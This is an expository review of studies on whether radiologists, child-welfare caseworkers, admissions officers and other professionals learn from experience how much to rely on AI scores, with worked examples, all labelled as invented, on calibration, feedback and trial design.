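Eight sites in the hospital system introduced the AI between August 2019 and July 2022. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues had 53,880 scans with both an AI result and a radiologist's diagnosis. The AI raised an alert on 10.7% of them. On average, radiologists accepted 84% of its alerts and agreed with 97% of its negative results.

Radiologists rejected nearly 30% of the alerts in the first year but only 12% or 13% by the second, and the rate stayed near that level. Throughout, they diagnosed a clot in 2% to 3% of the cases in which the AI found none.

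Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest several explanations for the fall in rejections. Radiologists may have seen what happened to patients and learned that the alerts were usually right. They may have developed automation bias, which means relying too much on a machine and checking less themselves. Or their employers may have encouraged them to go along with the AI to avoid missing a clot. The researchers couldn't choose between these explanations because they had no independent record of which alerts were right. The next table uses 100 invented alerts, 85 of them right, to show why such a record matters.

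| | Right alerts rejected | Wrong alerts rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 18 of 85 | 12 of 15 | 79 |
| Later, if radiologists learned to recognise the AI's errors | 1 of 85 | 11 of 15 | 95 |
| Later, if radiologists just accepted more alerts | 9 of 85 | 3 of 15 | 79 |

The rejection rate falls from 30% to 12% either way. Even the last row doesn't necessarily show automation bias, because a radiologist who has learned that 85% of alerts are right has good reason to accept more of them. She now misses nine clots instead of 18, but she also treats 12 patients instead of three for clots they don't have.

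Other changes could also have lowered the rejection rate. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues count years from the AI's introduction, not from each radiologist's first day with it. The average radiologist was active for only 1.7 years of the AI period, so some who rejected many alerts at first may have left. The developer also improved the interface during this period.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues divided the radiologists into four groups by how many such scans they read, from a median of seven to a median of 982, and every group accepted between 83% and 85% of alerts. This counts somewhat against individual learning, since one might expect radiologists who learned from their own cases to accept more alerts if they read more scans, but it isn't decisive. Radiologists with few scans may have started late and heard from colleagues how good the AI was, and their average is imprecise because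 each had so few alerts.

The radiologists may also have had little feedback to learn from. Only about 5% of the patients whose alert a radiologist rejected had another scan within 30 days, or 26 patients, judging by the published percentages. On the second scan, the AI and the radiologist agreed that there was no clot in 17 cases and that there was a clot in eight. The radiologists had not necessarily missed those eight clots the first time, because a clot can form between scans. Treatment can also dissolve a clot. Even when the AI and the radiologist had both seen a clot on the first scan, both saw one again in only 36% of the repeat scans. Radiologists can learn outcomes in other ways, such as from the treating doctor, but the study did not record how often they did.

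### How far should radiologists have converged?

Averages can hide large differences between people. In the fifth year, radiologists at the 95th percentile still rejected about half of the alerts, while the median radiologist rejected none. They may have learned very different things about the same AI, but this difference alone doesn't prove it.

People who had all learned the same relation between an alert and a clot would still respond to alerts differently, because they would see different things on a scan and some would treat at a lower chance of a clot than others. If radiologists learned to recognise every wrong alert, their rejection rates would settle at the share of alerts that were wrong.

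Chance also produces differences between radiologists, especially when each sees few alerts. The median radiologist read 5.4 of these scans a month, or about seven alerts a year. If every radiologist had the same 12% chance of rejecting an alert, 41% of those with seven alerts would reject none in a year, and 4% would reject three or more, a rate of at least 43%. Of those with only two alerts, 21% would reject one and appear to distrust the AI half the time.

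The spread in the published figures is therefore weaker evidence of lasting disagreement than it looks. The people at the top of the range may also change from year to year. Still, chance doesn't readily explain why the 95th percentile of rejection rates fell from about 65% in the first year to 30% in the second and then rose to about 50%, unless radiologists had fewer alerts each by the end. The busiest quarter of radiologists would be a better test. Someone with 982 scans has seen about 105 alerts. If everyone had the same 12% chance of rejecting an alert, 95% of people with that many would have rejection rates between about 6% and 18%, so a radiologist who rejected half of hers would clearly be doing something different from her colleagues.

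Radiologists who reject an AI's alerts equally often may do so for different reasons. The AI's developer recorded how often each radiologist moved the cursor over the image that had triggered an alert. Radiologists who did this for about 8% of alerts accepted 81% of alerts, the same share as those who did it for about 45%. Those in between, at about 26%, accepted 91%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the least active group ignored the AI, while the most active group examined its evidence and found faults. If that is right, two radiologists with the same rejection rate could have learned very different amounts.

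### Combining a probability with one's own reading

Hospital records rarely show how likely radiologists think an abnormality is. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues collected these judgments in an experiment, reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023 working paper, revised November 2025). They asked 227 professional radiologists to judge chest X-rays from 324 former patients of Stanford's hospitals. For each abnormality, the radiologists estimated the probability that it was present and recommended whether to treat or follow up.

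Depending on the experimental condition, radiologists also saw the AI's probability for each abnormality on a list, the patient's clinical history, both, or neither. The researchers compared the radiologists' answers with the pooled judgment of five experienced chest specialists, because many of the abnormalities have no definitive test.

The AI distinguished patients with an abnormality from those without it better than 78% of the radiologists did. Seeing its probabilities moved the radiologists' estimates closer to the AI's but did not improve their accuracy on average. Their accuracy improved when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, and fell when its probability was in the middle of the scale. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, brought their estimates about 4% closer to the specialists' judgment.

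To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared radiologists' estimates for the same patient with and without the AI. They described the estimate with the AI by this equation:

log-odds of final estimate = b · (evidence from the AI) + d · (log-odds of own estimate)

The AI's evidence is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the AI's output if the abnormality is present divided by the probability of that output if it is absent. Someone who combined this evidence perfectly with their own reading would have weights b and d both equal to 1, provided that the evidence term counts only what the AI adds to that reading. The best-fitting version of the model tested had b = 0.26 and d = 0.87, and in it radiologists treated the AI's evidence as if it were independent of their own.

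The AI's output was not independent of the radiologist's own estimate, because both came largely from the same X-ray. Suppose that one patient in ten has an abnormality. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance at 40%, while the AI shows 30%. Because 30% is well above the usual 10%, the AI's output on its own multiplies the odds of an abnormality by about 3.9. With the weights the researchers estimated, and ignoring a constant they also fitted, the radiologist's estimate rises from 40% to 50%, which is higher than either figure. But if the AI gave 30% because of the same faint shadow, its output should probably have lowered her estimate.

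When two opinions overlap, the second should get less weight, so a weight of 0.26 doesn't mean that radiologists used a quarter of the information the AI could have given them. But the AI's evidence also got weights well below 1, at 0.23 and 0.49, in the versions of the equation that allowed for overlap. Radiologists made both mistakes at once, and the researchers' figures show how the effects cancelled out. The last column of the table gives the change in error, measured as the distance between a radiologist's probability and the specialists' verdict of 0 or 1.

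| Effect of treating the AI's evidence as independent | Share of estimates | Change in error with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the radiologist the right way, and not too far | 24.7% | −0.111 |
| Moves the radiologist the right way, but possibly too far | 53.8% | +0.033 |
| Moves the radiologist the wrong way | 21.5% | +0.043 |

Weighted by the size of the groups, the average change is almost exactly zero.

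General distrust does not explain these results well. Only 16% of the radiologists who answered a final survey thought the AI was inaccurate. Before they began, the radiologists had read about the AI's performance and seen its output for 50 example patients. Li and Steyvers's participants also learned from 50 cases, but they found out after each one whether the AI was right. Agarwal and colleagues describe examples that paired an X-ray with the AI's output. Such examples can show people what the AI's probabilities look like, but not how often they are right.

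The experiment was designed to vary the information radiologists had, not to teach them. They became faster with practice but no more accurate, and paying some of them for accuracy made no significant difference. About 60% had used AI in radiology before, and whatever they learned from it did not prevent the mistakes, although they may have used quite different systems.

The results do show that clinicians may need to learn more than how often patients with a given score have the condition. A radiologist could know this exactly for a displayed 30% and still misuse the figure, because she also needs to know how much it adds to what she has already seen. Learning that would take many more outcomes. If she divided the AI's probabilities into five bands and her own estimates into five more, there would be 25 combinations. It takes 86 outcomes to notice that a "90%" means 80%. If she needed that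 many for each combination, she would need 2,150 in total, even if her cases were spread evenly.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, a hospital would do better to leave most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its output. They calculate that many more patients would benefit from a radiologist working with AI if radiologists correctly combined the AI's output with their own judgment, so training could be very valuable.

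### Telling radiologists how well they and the AI did

A simple way to train people is to show them their own results next to the AI's. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* with eight practising radiologists and an AI that detects prostate cancer on MRI scans. The researchers knew from biopsies which patients had a significant cancer.

In the first round, each radiologist diagnosed 75 cases, saw the AI's yes-or-no answer with an outline of any suspicious area, and then gave a final diagnosis. At least 30 days later, the radiologists saw a page of statistics on the first round. It showed their accuracy before and after seeing the AI's answers, the AI's own accuracy, how often they had changed their minds, and whether they had been right to. They had to answer a question about the page before continuing. They then diagnosed 100 cases,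 50 of them from the first round, and this time saw the AI's answer from the start.

| Diagnoses of the 50 repeated cases | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Radiologists alone, first round | 62.5% |
| Radiologists with AI, first round | 65.7% |
| Radiologists with AI, second round, after the statistics | 64.7% |
| AI alone | 70.0% |

The statistics did not significantly improve any measure of accuracy. Reliance changed only a little, with radiologists' final diagnoses matching the AI's in 75.5% of cases in the first round and 78.4% in the second. This small rise might have nothing to do with the statistics, because in the second round the radiologists saw the AI's answer before forming their own, and half of the cases were new. In the first round, they made their own diagnosis first, and when the AI contradicted it, they changed it only 20% of the time.

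The radiologists still chose badly when to overrule the AI. In the second round they went against it in about 22 of the 100 cases and were right in 35% of those. To do better, they would have needed to know which cases the AI was likely to get wrong, but the statistics gave only totals. Zonca and colleagues showed their participants similar figures on advisers' accuracy, which also did little to improve their decisions.

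Another reason not to blame the radiologists for learning too little is that each had only weak evidence that the AI was better. On average, a radiologist and the AI initially disagreed about 23 of the 75 cases, and the AI was right in about 14 of them. If the two had been equally good, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 9 would have occurred by chance about 40% of the time. A radiologist looking only at her own results could reasonably have thought that the AI had been lucky. Chen and colleagues could draw a firmer conclusion because they had all eight radiologists' results. Showing each radiologist the combined record would have given them stronger evidence at no extra cost.

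The study had only eight participants and no group that went without the statistics, so it can't rule out a modest benefit. Its results suggest that a summary of past accuracy is unlikely to greatly change how experts use an AI, much as better estimates did not change how the physicians treated sore throats.

### What radiologists say they have learned

Radiologists who use AI every day give a more favourable account. *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong, 2026) reports interviews with ten AI experts and 11 radiologists in Thailand who had each used AI for chest X-rays for four years. The radiologists read about 31 chest X-rays a day. At 240 working days a year, each would have read nearly 30,000 over the four years, so they had plenty of cases to learn from.

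Several of the radiologists said they had learned where the AI goes wrong. "We know which findings it's good or weak at," said one with 24 years of experience. Others said they rechecked certain findings because the AI often got them wrong. They mentioned recurring false alarms, in which the AI flagged nipple shadows, bones or heart monitor wires as disease.

Some of this is probably real learning. A radiologist can recognize a nipple shadow, so she can tell that the AI has made a mistake without waiting for an outcome. If the AI makes the same mistake every week, she should soon come to expect it.

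But she can learn this way only about errors she recognises. Suppose an AI makes 100 errors: 50 false alarms over nipple shadows and 50 small tumours it misses. If the radiologist notices 90% of the false alarms but only 20% of the missed tumours, she will know of 45 false alarms and ten missed tumours. She will sincerely report that the AI mostly has trouble with nipple shadows. She will then check its alerts near nipples more carefully and find still more false alarms there, even though half of the AI's errors are missed tumours, which she rarely notices.

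The way these radiologists work makes such a gap likely. Several said they form their own view first, then look at the AI's, and go back to the image if the two differ. One said that if the AI marks the same area that worries her, "then we're done." This is a sensible use of a second opinion, but it gives her no chance to discover a mistake that she and the AI both make. She is also unlikely to have seen the AI's rarest failures often enough to describe them.

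Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong studied how experts think about trust. They did not compare what the radiologists said with the errors their systems actually made, so we can't tell from the interviews which of the radiologists' beliefs about the AI were correct. The interviews also contain signs of uncertainty. After using such a system daily for four years, one radiologist with 14 years in the field still wanted to know roughly how accurate the AI was and what it was good and bad at.

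In the interviews, a radiologist with 28 years of experience said that newly qualified doctors are more likely to trust the AI without question. In the American study of blood clots, however, acceptance of the AI's alerts had no reliable relation to years since medical school. The two groups worked in different countries with different systems, so the claim may still be true in Thailand, but it would be risky to treat such impressions as facts.

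A hospital could test directly, without much difficulty, whether its radiologists know where the AI errs. It could show each radiologist 100 past X-rays with the AI's output and ask her, before she learned the diagnosis, how likely the AI was to be right about each. If she knew where it errs, her estimates would be lower for the outputs that were wrong. The X-rays would need to include cases that both the AI and most radiologists had missed, since she has had the least chance to learn about those errors.

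### Scores without a fixed meaning

Learning is harder still if the radiologist doesn't know how a score behaves, or if its behaviour changes. In *Is a score enough?*, Bernstein, van Assen and colleagues (2025) discuss the severity scores that many radiology systems show, which usually indicate how likely a disease is. They argue from hypothetical examples and did not study radiologists, but they identify several obstacles that experiments with a single invented AI leave out.

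Companies use different scales for their AI scores. One breast-screening system scores mammograms from 1 to 10, and another gives percentages. A radiologist may use several systems in a day, or even for one patient, so what she learns about one scale may be wrong for the next.

A radiologist may also not know how a system distributes its scores. If only 2% of patients score 3 or higher on a scale from 0 to 5, a 3 is among the most suspicious results, even though it looks middling. She sees a score for every patient, so she can pick up the distribution without knowing who turned out to have cancer. But experience alone won't show her how many patients with a 3 have cancer, and the company's figures may not apply to her patients, because the disease may have been more or less common among the patients it studied.

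The scores can also change over time. Bernstein and colleagues imagine a system that raises too many false alarms, so an update makes it less cautious, and images that used to get a 3 now get a 2. A radiologist who had learned to order further tests at 3 would stop ordering them for these patients, even though her own threshold had not changed. Bernstein and colleagues expect radiologists' understanding of the scores to lag behind changes to the systems.

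As a remedy, they propose showing each score with two error rates, which a hospital would calculate from its own past cases. The false discovery rate is the share of patients at or above that score who do not have the disease. The false omission rate is the share of patients below that score who have the disease. In their example, a breast-cancer score of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 has a false discovery rate of 98% and a false omission rate of 0.24%. A radiologist would then know that only 2% of patients who score 0.2 or higher have cancer, which she might not have guessed from the score alone.

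This would replace a great deal of slow learning, but users could misread these rates too. Suppose that 50 patients score exactly 6 and five of them have cancer, while another 50 score 7 or higher and 25 of them have cancer. The false discovery rate at a score of 6 is 70%, because it covers everyone who scored 6 or higher, and 70 of those 100 patients do not have cancer. Someone might infer that a patient with a 6 has a 30% chance of cancer, when the true figure is 10%. For a decision about one patient, clinicians would find it easier to use the share of past patients with the same score who had the disease, though a hospital would need more cases to estimate that share for every score.

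Bernstein and colleagues expect their error rates to make radiologists more consistent and more accurate. They suggest testing this by having radiologists read the same images with and without the rates, at least a month apart. This test would show whether the rates help immediately, but not what radiologists learn over months of using them.

### How a trial could separate learning from other changes

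Few trials are designed to detect whether people's behaviour changes as they use an algorithm more. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials in which people made decisions with the help of an algorithm. Only 51 dealt with this possibility.

A proposed trial would randomly assign clinicians to different schedules of access to the same AI. Some would use it throughout the trial and some would never use it. Others would start without it and get it at different times, and the rest would start with it and lose it at different times. The AI must not change during the trial. The table gives invented results for the sixth month.

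| Clinician's history with the AI | Uses the AI in month six | Correct decisions in month six |
|---|---|---|
| Never used it | No | 70% |
| Uses it for the first time | Yes | 76% |
| Has used it from the start | Yes | 71% |
| Used it until month six, then lost it | No | 66% |

Wang and Baiocchi define four effects, each of which is a difference between two of these groups. They measure them by what happens to patients, but correct decisions make a simpler example. The immediate effect compares first-time users with clinicians who never had the AI, and is a gain of 6 points here. The habituation effect compares long-term users with first-time users, and is a loss of 5 points. The global effect compares long-term users with clinicians who never had the AI. It is the sum of the other two:

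global effect = immediate effect + habituation effect = 6 − 5 = 1 point

The skilling effect is the difference in performance between clinicians who have just lost the AI and those who never had it. Here, those who had lost it did 4 points worse, which suggests that their own skills have declined.

The comparison that includes both first-time and long-term users shows that the AI helped a good deal at first and that clinicians then used it less well, as one would expect if they checked its output less and less. If they had learned when to trust it, long-term users would have done better than first-time users. An ordinary trial that compared clinicians with and without the AI would show only the 1-point gain, from which one might conclude that the AI hardly matters.

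All four groups work in the same month, so a change in treatment guidelines or in the mix of patients affects them alike. The records of the blood-clot AI don't have this advantage. Its eight sites introduced it at different times, which weren't chosen at random. Many radiologists also worked at more than one site, so some would already have known the AI when another site introduced it. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan to use the staggered start to estimate the AI's effects, and will have to account for this overlap.

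Many trials instead decide at random for each patient whether the clinician sees the AI's output. Every clinician then gets used to the AI, which changes how she decides without it. If seeing the AI for half of her patients affected a clinician as much as seeing it for all of them, the trial in the invented example would compare 71% accuracy with the AI to 66% without it. It would report a gain of 5 points, although introducing the AI would raise accuracy by only 1 point.

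Wang and Baiocchi's design could show whether experience with an AI makes decisions better or worse, but an improvement would not prove that clinicians had learned what its scores mean. They might have learned to use the interface, or to look at the heat map first. A trial could separate these explanations by also randomizing which clinicians are told the outcomes of their cases, together with the AI's original output and score. In a sample of cases, all the clinicians would estimate how likely the AI was to be right before making their decision. If clinicians learn what the scores mean from outcomes, the estimates of those told the outcomes should move closer to the AI's actual accuracy at each score than the other group's. Learning the interface would not produce that difference, because both groups would get the same practice with it.

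Such a trial would need many clinicians. Wang and Baiocchi find that their design removes bias but makes the results less precise, because it spreads people over many groups. Adding outcome feedback would divide each group again. The eight radiologists in the prostate study would be too few to fill the groups.

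## What have analysts, caseworkers and content moderators learned from working with AI scores?

In parts of the United States, social workers can look up a computer-generated risk score before deciding whether to send an investigator in response to a report of suspected child abuse or neglect. Researchers have studied many thousands of these decisions, which provide much more data than a study of eight radiologists can. Workers often depart from the score, sometimes with good results, but it is much less clear that experience with the score taught them when to do so.

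The score usually runs from 1 to 20 and predicts how likely the authorities are to remove the child from home within two years. It is a rank, not a probability. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) studied a Colorado county where a score of 15 meant a 14% chance of removal and a score of 20 meant 48%. Someone who took 15 out of 20 to mean a 75% chance would overestimate the risk there more than fivefold. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) reports that a score of 20 meant 35% in Douglas County, also in Colorado. The screens in both counties showed the percentages too, but workers discussed only the 1–20 score.

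Outcomes would rarely correct this mistake. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes a large western county where a screening team discusses up to four reports in a meeting and workers attend several meetings a month. With four reports a meeting and four meetings a month, a worker would see about 190 reports a year. Only about 2% of children there were removed from home within two years, so if each report involved one child, a year's reports would lead to about four removals. Some might happen as late as two years after the report, and the worker might never hear about any of them because other staff do the investigations.

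The score also measures something different from what the worker must decide. Both Colorado tools use past records and leave out the new allegation. Grimon and Mills give the example of a child with no history and a clear allegation of sexual abuse, which the agency must by law investigate whatever the score. A child with a long history may score 20 even though the new report describes nothing that the law counts as abuse. A worker who goes against the score in these cases may still understand it correctly.

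### Scores that were wrong by accident

An older study, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), examined what workers at the child protection hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did when a fault made some risk scores wrong. The county had introduced the score in August 2016. Some of the tool's database queries wrongly returned zero, so it could miss parts of a family's history. The researchers later recalculated the scores and found that most were equal or close to the ones workers had seen.

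The tool also marked investigation as "mandatory" for the families at highest risk of having a child removed, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to skip it.

| What workers saw | Share of reports they sent for investigation |
|---|---|
| Score of 11–15, when the correct score was higher | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11–15, in other cases | About 30% |
| "Mandatory" flag, all cases | 66% |
| "Mandatory" flag that the correct score did not justify | 57% |

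Workers clearly did not follow the displayed score blindly. But this doesn't show that they had learned to recognise bad scores, because they had heard the call and could read the family's correct records. A worker who never looked at the score would still have investigated more of the families with worrying records, which alone could produce the gap between 60% and 30%.

The workers paid some attention to the tool. Of the families whose correct score justified the flag, they investigated 58% before the tool was introduced and 71% afterwards. The approval rule may have caused some of that rise, because it made flagged cases harder to close whatever the worker thought of the score.

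The workers do not seem to have noticed the fault itself. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest they might have if the tool had displayed the information behind each score. People can apparently correct individual scores without learning that the tool keeps making the same error. They may then be less prepared for cases where records are sparse and they have only the score to go on.

The workers' corrections seem to have been sensible. When workers sent investigators to families whose displayed score of 11–15 was too low, the investigators opened a case for more than half of them, compared with 15% of the other families in that band. The investigators may have relied on some of the same records, so their decisions are not fully independent confirmation. The workers had also learned the job before the score existed, and the experience that helped them overrule the tool may have come from that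 period. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who start with the score would do as well, but they can't tell from their data.

### Learning to predict the score

Eiermann and colleagues used transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, in which workers discussed 207 reports. Only some teams, chosen at random, could use the score. These teams discussed each report before looking up its score, and sometimes they guessed the score first. In one exchange, a worker guessed 8 and stuck with that guess after hearing that the family's history was not too bad.

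The workers had clear ideas about what raised a score, expecting a high one for a family with many earlier reports and a low one for a family with none. This is easy to learn because the score appears moments after the worker guesses it. But she can't learn from the score whether the tool's prediction came true. She can therefore become good at predicting the score without learning anything about how well it predicts what happens to the family.

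Even the workers' ideas about the score were partly wrong. Some thought that a parent's criminal record would raise it, although the tool had no data on criminal records. If families with criminal records also tend to have long histories with child protection, their scores will often be high anyway, and workers' experience will seem to confirm the mistake.

Workers did not question scores that matched their own view. When a score did not match, they usually attributed the difference to something the tool overemphasised or could not take into account, such as a recent divorce or help the family was already getting. They mostly dismissed scores in the middle of the scale. Someone who responds this way has little reason to change her opinion of the tool, because she takes a match as support for her own judgment and blames a mismatch on the tool's limits. Many of the explanations were reasonable,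 though, since the tool did lack the information workers mentioned.

Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. They also found no significant relation between scores and decisions, but the estimate is imprecise. For a score ten points higher, it ranges from about 60% lower odds of an investigation to about 80% higher odds. The recordings began soon after the tool arrived, and the researchers could not follow individual workers from one meeting to the next, so they could not tell from the transcripts whether anyone's use of the score changed with practice.

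Training had left gaps in workers' understanding of their AI tools. Workers in Douglas County had three hours of training, and some admitted that they had not read the materials. In Allegheny County, workers had little or no opportunity to learn about their tool or how to work with it, according to *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (2022).

### An effect that faded

Haim and Vaithianathan come closest to showing what happens over time. They analysed about 130,000 records from October 2020 to September 2023, each covering one child in one report. The county introduced its score in December 2021, but for technical reasons only teams that met in the morning could see it. Access to the score led teams to investigate fewer low-risk families and to choose a less intrusive form of assessment for some others. These effects were small, appeared mainly in the early months and then weakened.

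The effect may have faded because workers learned that the score was of little use, or because they learned a great deal from it. Workers signed up for teams to suit their schedules, so the same person could work with scores at some times and without them at others. The table gives invented figures for the share of low-risk families that teams investigate.

| | Morning teams, with the score | Afternoon teams, without it | Difference |
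|---|---|---|---|
| First months | 30% | 36% | 6 points |
| Later, if workers stopped using the score | 36% | 36% | None |
| Later, if workers learned from it which families to leave alone | 30% | 30% | None |

In the last row, workers apply in the afternoon what they learned from the morning scores. Comparing morning and afternoon teams would then show no effect, even though the scores had changed everyone's decisions.

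The fading may also have some other cause. The county's records from before the launch did not reliably show which teams met in the morning. After the launch, morning teams investigated 48% of reports, while afternoon teams investigated 37%. Haim and Vaithianathan adjust for many differences between the reports, but such a large gap makes a small effect of the score hard to isolate.

### Too many warnings and too little time

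People may also follow a score less because they have no time to act on it. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, describe how this could happen without any learning about accuracy. They consider cases in which the AI recommends something other than what the person would have decided alone, and model the chance that the person follows it. Simple versions of two of their models are:

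limited capacity: chance of following = b − a · (share of past cases flagged as high risk)

low trust: chance of following = b − a · (share of past cases in which the AI was wrong)

Here b is the person's starting tendency to follow the AI, and a is how strongly she reacts to what she has seen. She must know the outcomes for the low-trust model to apply, but not for the capacity model, because she can count warnings without knowing which were right. The table uses b = 0.9 and a = 1 for a person who sees the AI's prediction in every case.

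| | Cases flagged | AI wrong | Follows the AI, limited capacity | Follows the AI, low trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 20% | 10% | 70% | 80% |
| More flags, equally accurate | 50% | 10% | 40% | 80% |
| Equally many flags, less accurate | 20% | 40% | 70% | 50% |

Researchers can't tell which model applies from a fall in reliance alone. Changing the number of flags while keeping the error rate constant, or the reverse, would help distinguish the models.

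Simple arithmetic can produce the same effect. Suppose a fraud analyst has time to open 200 alerts and opens all 200 that score high. If an update doubles the number of high-scoring alerts to 400, she can open only half of them. Her measured reliance falls from 100% to 50%, though she may trust the score as much as before.

Capacity probably matters in child protection, because agencies can investigate only so many families. Allegheny County's workers investigated around 45% of reports both before and after the county introduced the score. If a tool flagged 60% of reports in an agency that could investigate 45%, workers would be unable to investigate at least a quarter of the flagged families, however accurate the flags were. A limit like this can also hide learning, because workers who discovered that the scores were too high across the board might still investigate the same number of families,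 and largely the same ones.

Raji and Liu tested their ideas by simulation, using data from an experiment with one judge, so they did not observe anyone running out of capacity. They acknowledge that the evidence is mixed and that people short of time may instead rely on an AI too much. In a third model, people respond more to a score the more often they see it. If that is right, workers who see scores in only half of their cases will use them less than if they saw them in every case, and an experiment designed this way will underestimate the effect of showing scores in all cases.

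### Better decisions without following the score

Grimon and Mills ran an experiment of this kind with real reports. For 17 months from November 2020, the county in their study randomly assigned whether the screening team had access to a family's score. The experiment covered 4,681 children, whose records the researchers linked to statewide hospital data.

Children whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions involving injuries. They also scored 0.05 standard deviations lower on an index of six hospital measures that may indicate maltreatment. The plausible range for that difference is almost zero to about 0.10, so the benefit could be very small. Grimon and Mills also found that far fewer of these children had extremely high values on the index, but they had not planned that analysis in advance.

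Teams achieved this by investigating more of the children who later came to harm and fewer of those in better health. They did not investigate more families overall, or more of the children with high scores. Notes from the meetings suggest that the score drew workers' attention to family structure and to recent changes in families with a known history. The score may also have saved them from summarising old records, leaving more time for the new allegation.

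Measuring learning by how closely workers followed the score would have missed this benefit. It is still uncertain whether the workers learned anything from outcomes, because the same pool of workers handled families with and without scores, so any general learning could have improved their decisions about both groups.

The teams in Douglas County, by contrast, hardly changed their decisions, although their tool was very similar. This may be because they looked up the score after reaching a first assessment, while teams in Grimon and Mills's county looked it up after hearing the allegation and before deliberating. Zonca and colleagues found that people who have already committed to an answer often change it too little when they receive advice. The two counties also differed in other ways, and the transcripts cover far fewer reports, so this explanation needs a direct test.

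### Learning to disagree as experts do

If real outcomes take two years to appear, an agency could let new workers practise on cases in quick succession. *Training Towards Critical Use* (2023) reports a randomised online experiment in which novices practised screening child maltreatment cases this way, with an AI's predictions. Afterwards, they disagreed with the AI in patterns that resembled those of experienced workers. Their explanations suggest that they had learned to use the written account of each case, which the AI did not have.

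The researchers measured what they call critical use, the ability to weigh a prediction against knowledge that only the human has. They deliberately did not judge participants by whether they followed the AI when it was right. This makes sense when the AI predicts removal from home but the worker has to decide whether a visit is justified. However, someone can use a prediction critically and still make a worse decision.

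Resembling experts is therefore good evidence of better decisions only if the experts have good reasons for disagreeing with the AI. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases and experienced workers overrule it in 25. If they correct 15 errors and spoil 10 right answers, they make 85 right decisions, but if they correct nine and spoil 16, they make 73. A novice who copied either group perfectly would look equally expert. In the prostate study, only about a third of the radiologists' overrulings were right, which puts them closer to the second group.

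Grimon and Mills estimate that teams with the score made better decisions than the score alone would have, which is some reason to trust experienced caseworkers. But the novices' training was not modeled on those workers, and a practice exercise lacks the time pressure and consequences of real screening. An agency could test whether practice improves decisions by randomly assigning some new workers to it and comparing what later happened to the children whose cases each group handled.

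### Admissions officers and a score that could have been different

In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) tested how college admissions officers use AI scores, in an experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective American university in the 2022 admissions cycle. They trained two models on slightly different past data, and both were about equally accurate at predicting admission. For each applicant, officers saw a score from 1 to 10 from one of the models, chosen at random, and did not know which model it came from.

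The two models gave different scores to 14,305 applicants (73%), with an average gap of about two points. Officers admitted about 4.4% of these applicants when the screen showed the higher score and 4.0% when it showed the lower one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21), and it did not grow steadily with the gap between the scores.

Lee and colleagues conclude that their data rule out effects larger than roughly one percentage point. This is good evidence that officers did not simply obey the score. But few applicants get in, so an effect within that limit could still matter to them. A rise of one point from 4%, for example, would increase an applicant's chance of admission by a quarter.

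The result also doesn't show that officers had learned how uncertain the score was. Lee and colleagues point out that officers may have given the score little weight, or relied on it but ignored small differences. Either would produce the same result. The university had introduced the score to help officers decide which applications deserved attention, not to recommend a decision.

Admissions officers would find it unusually hard to learn how useful this score was, because it predicts admission and they decide who gets in. If they admitted everyone with a score of 10, that score would look perfectly accurate. They could learn from experience how well the score matched their colleagues' decisions, but not whether those decisions were good.

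The experiment covered only one admissions cycle, so we can't tell from it whether officers' use of the score changed over the years. Lee and colleagues describe research by Stevenson and Doleac on Virginia judges, who sentenced people with higher risk scores more severely but used the scores less over time. As with the child protection teams, we can't tell from that decline what the judges had learned.

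### What comes back to analysts and moderators

The studies of caseworkers are only a rough guide to what fraud analysts, intelligence analysts and content moderators learn, because people in these jobs get different information about their decisions.

| Job | What the person may hear later | What this leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud analyst | Results of investigations, complaints from customers | Frauds that nobody investigated or reported |
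| Intelligence analyst | Later events | Events that a warning prevented, and questions that nobody ever answers |
| Content moderator | Rulings on appeals | Posts left up, and removals that nobody contested |
| Content moderator | Quality reviews of a sample of decisions | Mistakes that the moderator and the reviewer share |

Fraud analysts are in the best position of these people to learn whether a score was right, because investigating an alert can often establish whether the payment was fraudulent. For alerts they don't open, they can learn about some through random audits. An intelligence analyst may wait years to find out whether an AI was right about another government's intentions. A warning can also prevent the event it predicted, as treatment can after a hospital alert.

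Appeals can badly mislead a moderator about an AI's accuracy. Suppose she removes 1,000 posts that the AI scored at 90%, and the score is calibrated, so 100 of the removals are mistakes. If half of the mistaken removals are appealed, and 5% of the other 900 are, there will be 95 appeals, and about 50 will succeed. If she judged the AI by appeals alone, she would think it was wrong more than half the time at a score of 90%, rather than 10% of the time.

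Quality reviews avoid this problem if the reviewer picks decisions at random, but they measure whether the moderator agrees with the reviewer. If her pay or standing depends on these reviews, she has reason to learn which posts the reviewer will object to, and the AI's score becomes a cue to the reviewer's opinion. Similarly, a team in Douglas County worried that a supervisor might overturn its decision because of the score.

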